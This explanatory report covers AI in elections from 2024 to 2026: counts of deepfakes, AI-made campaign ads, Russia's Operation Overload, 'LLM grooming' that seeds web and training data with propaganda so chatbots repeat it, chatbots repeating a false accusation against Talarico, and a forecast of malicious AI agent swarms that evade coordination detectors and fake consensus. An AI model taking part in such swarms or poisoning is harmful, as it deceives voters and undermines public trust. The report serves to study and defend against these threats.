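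A fake doesn't have to be technically good, because people who already dislike a candidate will pass on a cheap fake, meaning real material that someone has edited or put in a false context without AI. They may not need a picture at all. Trump kept repeating the false claim that many non-citizens were voting, and PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that by October over half of Americans were concerned about non-citizens voting.

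Simon and Altay support their case with counts from several countries:

| Who counted | What they counted | AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes in the 2024 British general election | 16 cases |
| Alan Turing Institute | The same in the EU and French elections | 11 cases |
| Garimella and Chauchard | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | about 1% |
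| News Literacy Project | Examples of misinformation about the US election | about 6% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Items checked by fact-checkers in Bangladesh | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| Meta | Fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during elections | under 1% |

These counts probably all miss some AI content, because fact-checkers can only count the fakes they recognise. The shares also depend on what fact-checkers choose to examine. But the counts used different methods in different countries, and it would take a great many missed fakes to turn 1% or 6% into a large share.

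Wired's AI Elections Project logged 78 uses of AI in elections around the world, including the videos about Walz. Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, sorted them in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* and found no intent to deceive in 39. Most of the campaign uses were attempts to improve ordinary material. One California candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making the same fake without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars. Their coding sheet, *WIRED data*, lists $200 for stage actors for the Walz video.

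The cost argument is stronger for a single video than for bulk text. The sheet lists an editor at $9 to $24 a page. At the lower rate, CopyCop's 19,000 articles a month would have cost $171,000 if each filled one page. The sheet also lists software that swaps in synonyms for $99 a year, though this would have produced worse articles. Either way, AI saved the Russians the most money on bulk articles, which people were least likely to share.

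The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body, collected a larger set of 215 incidents from media reports across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) describes AI's role as harmful in 69% of the incidents. Foreign actors produced 20%, candidates and parties produced 25%, and 46% had no identifiable source. CIVICUS treats all 215 as deepfake disinformation, which is too broad, since it also reports that 38% of the incidents involving national parties and candidates were beneficial.

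IPIE's figure of 69% and Kapoor and Narayanan's figure of half are compatible, because a use of AI can be harmful without being meant to deceive. The Princeton sheet classes pornographic deepfakes of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and hateful ads by Germany's far right as not deceptive. It classes five cases of people relying on faulty AI output the same way, including Copilot's errors about the European elections.

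### Harm without a change in votes

The counts measure how many fakes there were, and the advertising experiments test whether such messages change votes. *Brave New Ballot*, from IFES, an organisation that supports elections around the world, objects that misuse of AI can damage democracy in ways unrelated to who wins. The best-known example is the liar's dividend, a term from a 2018 academic paper. Once people know that AI can fake a video, a politician can dismiss a real one as fake.

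Trump tried this at least twice, calling both a montage of his own gaffes and a photo of the crowd at a Harris event AI-generated. Thousands of people had been at the event, and journalists had taken their own photographs. Some users argued that the photo must be fake because the side of Harris's plane didn't reflect the crowd, but the Atlantic Council (2024) explains that the plane was angled away from it. A recording of a private conversation would be much harder to defend against such a claim, because there might be no other witness to confirm it.

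*Don't Panic (Yet)* accepts that the danger is real but doubts that AI adds much to it. Politicians have always denied embarrassing evidence, and their supporters tend to believe them whatever the excuse. The essay does cite a small German experiment in which people who had seen deepfakes gave all kinds of media less credibility, even after learning that the deepfakes were fake. This loss of credibility harms truthful sources, and it would not show up in election results or a count of viral fakes. Simon and Altay claim only that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections, and leave room for subtler ones.

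### Campaigns take up AI in 2026

American campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The multiple is so large because the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. By 11 October 2026, it had found $137 million, spent on 220 videos (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

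These sums are the cost of showing the ads. Some of the videos contain very little AI, yet an ad counts in full even if AI only replaced stock footage of a handshake. But researchers also miss ads, since they find them through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own viewing. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes its total as an undercount.

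More than 70% of the 220 videos did not disclose the use of AI. In May, when the researchers knew of only 33 ads, the figure was 52%. Campaigns may have become less open, or the researchers may have become better at spotting AI without a label. Because they find some ads by searching for disclaimers, the true share of undisclosed ads is probably higher.

It is often legal to leave an AI disclaimer off a political ad. More than 30 states had laws on AI in political advertising by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), but the laws differ in what they cover. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, link the missing labels to these differences. Enforcement is at an early stage. OPB (2026) reported in July that Oregon was investigating a losing Republican congressional candidate over his AI videos, in a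 test of a two-year-old law.

The best-known fake of the 2026 campaign was an ad that the Republican Ken Paxton ran in the Texas Senate race. It showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. Because the ad had a named sponsor, Talarico knew whom to answer, and he publicly accused his opponents of lying. In 2024, Walz had faced anonymous accusations that US intelligence attributed to Russia only weeks after they appeared.

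The 2026 figures show that one part of the 2024 verdict no longer holds. Simon and Altay had argued that AI could not have had much effect partly because campaigns rarely used it to persuade. Campaigns held back partly because they feared a backlash. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants and influencers made their use of AI obvious, or used it for promotion, to limit legal risks and damage to their reputations. By 2026 that caution was fading, which an analyst quoted by PolitiFact attributed partly to the Trump administration's own AI imagery. Unlike CopyCop, whose articles never found an audience, campaigns can also pay to reach one.

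The rest of the verdict has held up better. The $187 million spent on showing AI-made ads is no evidence that they changed votes. Simon and Altay also argued that politicians' willingness to mislead matters more than the technology, and Paxton's ad fits that view well. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, worries that voters will gradually give up on knowing what is true and stop believing anything.

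## Russian operations in 2025 and 2026: mass production, LLM grooming and swarms

Russia's campaigns continued after the 2024 elections. In July 2025 Gilbert reported on Operation Overload, the Russia-aligned campaign that impersonates news outlets and experts. CheckFirst, a Finnish research organisation, and its partner Reset Tech had just published their third report on it. Other researchers call the campaign Matryoshka or Storm-1679. It is separate from Storm-1516, the network behind the smears of Tim Walz.

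### How Operation Overload works

Antibot4Navalny, a group of Russian activists, and the news agency AFP exposed part of the campaign in January 2024. *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024) described it more fully that June. The operators usually make several fakes for each story in different formats, which Atanasova and colleagues call "content amalgamation": a video with a broadcaster's logo, a screenshot of an article that no newspaper published, a photo of graffiti, a counterfeit Instagram story. ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025) gives an example from early 2025, when the operators were attacking USAID, the American aid agency. One video claimed that USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. Another post used the Wall Street Journal's branding, and a doctored photo showed graffiti in California of President Volodymyr Zelensky tearing the word "USAID" apart. Someone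 who sees two or three of these may think separate sources confirm the story.

The fakes appear first in Russian-language Telegram channels, then on websites that support the Kremlin. Fake accounts on X then send them to newsrooms and fact-checkers and ask whether they are true, and the operators follow up with the same request by email. The operators targeted more than 800 organisations on X. Twenty organisations gave Atanasova and colleagues 221 emails in total, nearly all from Gmail accounts whose owners posed as concerned citizens. The emails came from Monday to Friday and stopped over the long Ascension Day weekend, so sending them was probably somebody's job.

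These requests take up fact-checkers' time, and a published debunking spreads the story to people who would never have opened a pro-Russian Telegram channel. One sender came close to admitting this after a Correctiv journalist replied in February 2024 with an assessment of the false stories. The sender expressed respect for the assessment and asked whether as many people as possible could see Correctiv's work.

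AI matters most in the videos. ISD found that about 40% of those from the first quarter of 2025 appeared to combine real footage of an academic, reporter or police officer with AI-generated speech. The operators cloned academics' voices about four times as often as those of people in other fields, probably because viewers trust professors but don't know what a particular one sounds like. Before the German election of February 2025, the campaign issued fake terror warnings in the names of German, American, British and Israeli intelligence agencies. One post said voting was not worth dying for unless the vote was for the far-right AfD.

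### More fakes, and more removals

Atanasova and colleagues collected over 250 items from August 2023 to April 2024, or about 28 a month. The third report counted 587 in eight months, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, or about 73 a month. According to the summary on CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* page, the later count began in September 2024. If it covered nine months, the rate was about 65 a month. Either way, the monthly count more than doubled.

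The Alliance for Securing Democracy attributes the increase largely to AI tools that anyone can buy. These tools surely helped, but the researchers had also become better at finding the material. By 2025 they had followed the campaign for more than a year, and it had spread to Bluesky and TikTok, where they could find items the first count had not covered.

The 587 items attracted millions of views, but the views were unevenly distributed. In the first quarter of 2025, ISD found 135 items on X, and only one, the USAID video, drew much attention from real users. It passed 4.2 million views after a well-known conspiracy account shared it and other prominent accounts followed. Bots produced most of the likes and shares on the other items.

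The operators did worse the next quarter. ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics*, published on 17 July 2025, covered about 300 accounts. X had removed 73% of the posts in the sample, up from 20% a quarter earlier, and TikTok and Bluesky had each removed more than 90%. ISD found that the remaining posts got no notable organic engagement, meaning views, likes and shares from real people. On Bluesky they averaged less than one like each. The bots on X were easy to spot because one group made all its reposts of an item within the same minute, and another reposted exactly once a minute for hours. Some TikTok accounts had more likes than views.

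The operators had also simplified their work. The share of X posts impersonating individuals fell by 30 percentage points to 7%, while 70% impersonated media organisations. Even with cheap voice cloning, adding a Euronews logo to a video is quicker than faking a statement by a professor. The share of posts in English rose from 69% to 96%.

### The argument over coverage

ISD concluded from these results that researchers and journalists should cover Operation Overload only if it gained notable organic engagement or changed its tactics, or if a large dataset revealed patterns that would help platforms and users recognise its content. Routine reports can make a weak campaign look powerful and show its fakes to new people. The advice makes particular sense here because the operators write to journalists in the hope of coverage.

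ISD's figures support the conclusion that the campaign reached few real users on X, Bluesky and TikTok, but they don't show that it failed. Its operators also want to waste fact-checkers' time, which likes don't measure. ISD left out Telegram because posts there often seemed to be for Russian speakers. CheckFirst calls Telegram the campaign's central distribution hub, and Atanasova and colleagues thought it served primarily as propaganda for Russians.

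The USAID video is the best argument for continuing to monitor the operation. An ISD manager said in The Washington Post that one video in 100 gaining traction would be a win for the operation (ISD, 2025). One in 135 did that quarter, and fakes cost so little to make that the other 134 hardly matter. The people it impersonates also have a reason to want the fakes publicized. By mid-2025 the operators had used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions, and an academic whose cloned voice praises terrorists may need colleagues to know that such fakes exist.

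Warnings seem to have helped fact-checkers. SEECheck's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that the campaign continued in Southeast Europe but affected them much less, partly because they had learned to recognise it. This is a good reason to warn newsrooms, though that doesn't require a magazine story. CheckFirst advised against reporting isolated fakes and recommended explaining the campaign behind them. A story based on its report, like Gilbert's, can do this. It would also have met ISD's conditions, since the report covered nearly 600 items and a move to TikTok.

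### Faster and cheaper, but still clumsy

Operation Overload is fairly typical of influence operations that use AI. In November 2025, *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reviewed nine such operations for Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. The nine included Russian and Chinese campaigns and one that used celebrities' cloned voices to praise India. AI had helped the operations produce more content faster, but the quality stayed low and they still reached few real people.

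The operations often made basic mistakes. CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites, created more than 200 websites in 2025 and sometimes left its instructions to the AI in the published articles. A network very likely run from China rewrote stories from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, to hide their source, but used thumbnails with the CGTN logo.

This is less reassuring because researchers catch clumsy operations more easily than good ones, so any collection of known cases will make the whole field look clumsy. Graphika also relies heavily on visible reactions to judge reach. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount the view count because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. But plenty of real people watch YouTube without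 commenting, though some of the views may have come from bots.

### Propaganda for chatbots

LLM grooming means filling the web with propaganda so that chatbots repeat it. Chatbots can pick up the propaganda in training or through search, so a website that no human reads may still influence people.

AI companies train LLMs partly on text that automated crawlers collect from the web. If a false story appears on hundreds of sites, an LLM may learn it as what people usually write about the subject and later repeat it without looking anything up. Companies try to filter out duplicates and poor sources, but propagandists can use another LLM to reword each copy for almost nothing. The propagandists have to wait until a company trains a new model. Once it has, deleting the original pages doesn't change that model.

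Search is much faster. A chatbot that searches the web, as Copilot did in 2023, can use a false story in an answer within hours of its publication. The company can also fix the problem faster, by blocking the site or ranking a better source above it.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe influencing chatbots through their training data, and believe that Russia already does this. Their example is the Pravda network, pro-Kremlin sites that publish the same articles across hundreds of domains. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests to them that the sites are meant for web crawlers. Bret Schafer of the Alliance for Securing Democracy also thinks that authoritarian governments spread stories partly to influence later answers from search engines and chatbots.

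The design of the sites is only indirect evidence of a plan to train LLMs, because a site with few visitors can be useful in other ways. Operation Overload's emails, for example, sometimes linked to a French Pravda site as a place where the story had supposedly appeared. Proof of the plan also wouldn't show that it worked. To test that, a researcher could ask a chatbot, with its web search turned off, about a false claim found only on Pravda sites. If the chatbot repeated the details, it must have learned them in training.

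### The fake video about James Talarico

In October 2026, chatbots repeated a false, Russia-linked accusation of sexual misconduct against James Talarico, the Texas Senate candidate whom Ken Paxton's AI-generated ad had already mocked. An X account had posted the accusation on 20 October, the day after early voting began, in a video that was probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people saw the video in its first day, before X suspended the account. Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, which had made a very similar accusation against Walz two years earlier.

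The next morning, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. So did AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, which cited pages that didn't mention the accusation. The literal answer to NewsGuard's question was yes once the video existed, but a useful answer also had to say that the accusation came from an anonymous video and that nobody had confirmed it.

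The timing suggests that the failure comes from search rather than training, because no company trains and releases a new model overnight. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes it to a data void, a subject on which reliable information does not exist yet. In the first hours after a fake appears, the only pages about it may be those that spread it, so a search engine has nothing else to rank. Google News and ordinary search had the same problem with Kremlin propaganda in the 2010s.

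Both companies had announced midterm safeguards in September. The Council on Foreign Relations wants chatbots to warn users when information is scarce or poorly sourced, as many search engines do. Such a warning is probably the best available fix, because it doesn't require the chatbot to detect that the video is fake.

The council doubts that Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots and thinks it may just have benefited from them. It also says chatbots helped the claim reach far more people than a social media post could. The evidence for this is weak, because X shows how many people saw the video but there is no comparable figure for how many asked a chatbot about Talarico that morning. There is a stronger case that chatbots made the claim more credible, since a user who doubts an anonymous post on X may check it with Gemini, which would have backed it up.

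### The forecast of AI swarms

Gilbert's January 2026 story was about the same paper by Schroeder and colleagues, which appeared in the journal Science on 22 January. Its 22 authors include the journalist Maria Ressa, and Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who had tested chatbots on believers in conspiracy theories. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep lasting identities and memories;
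- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to engagement, to the platform and to people's replies;
- need very little human supervision;
- can operate on several platforms.

Swarms would be a large change from Operation Overload's bots, which can be detected because they repost in the same minute. Most detection methods look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent, but agents in a swarm would post at different times and in different styles. They could study who follows whom in a community, join it, pick up its slang, and stay for years because they don't tire. They could also publish many versions of a message, measure which gets the best response, and spread that one while testing the next.

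Fake agreement is the most important danger the paper describes. People form opinions partly by noticing what others seem to think. Agreement among a hundred strangers is some evidence for a view if each reached it separately, but a hundred accounts run by one operator should count as one. A swarm could place agents among both conservatives and liberals to make a view look popular in each group. Schroeder and colleagues also warn of mass harassment that looks spontaneous, attempts to discourage particular voters from voting, and enough fake conversation to affect the training of later LLMs.

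The paper presents these harms as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms and governments behave. The record of earlier operations doesn't support them either. The paper cites research on the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the material and found no effect on opinions or turnout. It attributes this partly to the limits of human staff, who couldn't write enough posts, test enough versions or keep going long enough. AI would remove those limits. But if the campaign failed because most people ignore political posts from strangers, adding more fake accounts won't help much. Operation Overload more than doubled its output and still reached few real users, which fits the second explanation. This is weak evidence, though, because its bots don't adapt or talk to anyone.

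The paper's evidence on persuasion has a similar gap. LLMs have changed firmly held beliefs in experiments, but the participants were willing, and Pennycook and Rand's chatbot was arguing for something true. An agent in a swarm must first get a stranger to listen, and then argue for something false. Other studies in the paper found that people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones. That would help an agent pass as a person, but it doesn't show that anyone would believe what the agent said.

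Some operations that OpenAI has exposed have features of a swarm. In Sneer Review, which OpenAI disclosed in June 2025, operators who were probably Chinese used ChatGPT to write both posts and the comments under them, a crude way to fake a discussion. Graphika later saw accounts on X using the same method to argue both for and against China, which suggests that a company with several clients ran them. The accounts repeated themselves every week and gained no real audience.

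In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt describes a more careful Russian effort. Its operators had ChatGPT write social media posts, mostly in English, with no sign that the writers were Russian. The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a group of experts in Israel, whose index of national sovereignty is favorable to Russia. The institute's website listed at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts who had never heard of it. According to Meta, the operators also tried to place invented research papers on real academic websites. The institute disputed the reporting. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of the third of six levels of reach, a level for operations that are active on several platforms and show some signs of a real audience.

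In both cases, people were still telling ChatGPT what to write. The closest example to a swarm in Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's review comes from leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that says it uses AI to profile people and write messages for each of them. As of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a sophisticated, large-scale campaign of that kind. A good swarm would be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is a weaker reason to doubt that one exists than it would be for ordinary bots.

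Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to search constantly for suspicious coordination and let outsiders audit the results. The detectors would analyze how accounts behave, so nobody would have to decide whether a post is true. They would make mistakes, because real protest movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, and a swarm could learn to imitate a protest movement. Researchers could prepare by simulating swarms on artificial networks, and users could choose to hide posts that a detector flags.

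Another proposal is to let people prove that they are human without giving their names. This would make it harder to run thousands of accounts, but many people have no official identification, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. The most dangerous idea, as the paper acknowledges, is to have labelled AI agents answer propaganda, since a government could use them against its critics.

Platforms have little financial reason to do any of this, because fake accounts raise the engagement figures that bring in advertising. The paper therefore suggests denying revenue to content that swarms spread, and removing non-compliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets. It also calls for an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities and other organisations that would publish verified reports of incidents. Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may want people to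 discover their swarms, because discovery spreads distrust. If the observatory reported how many real people an operation had reached, journalists could use that figure to decide whether to write about the operation.
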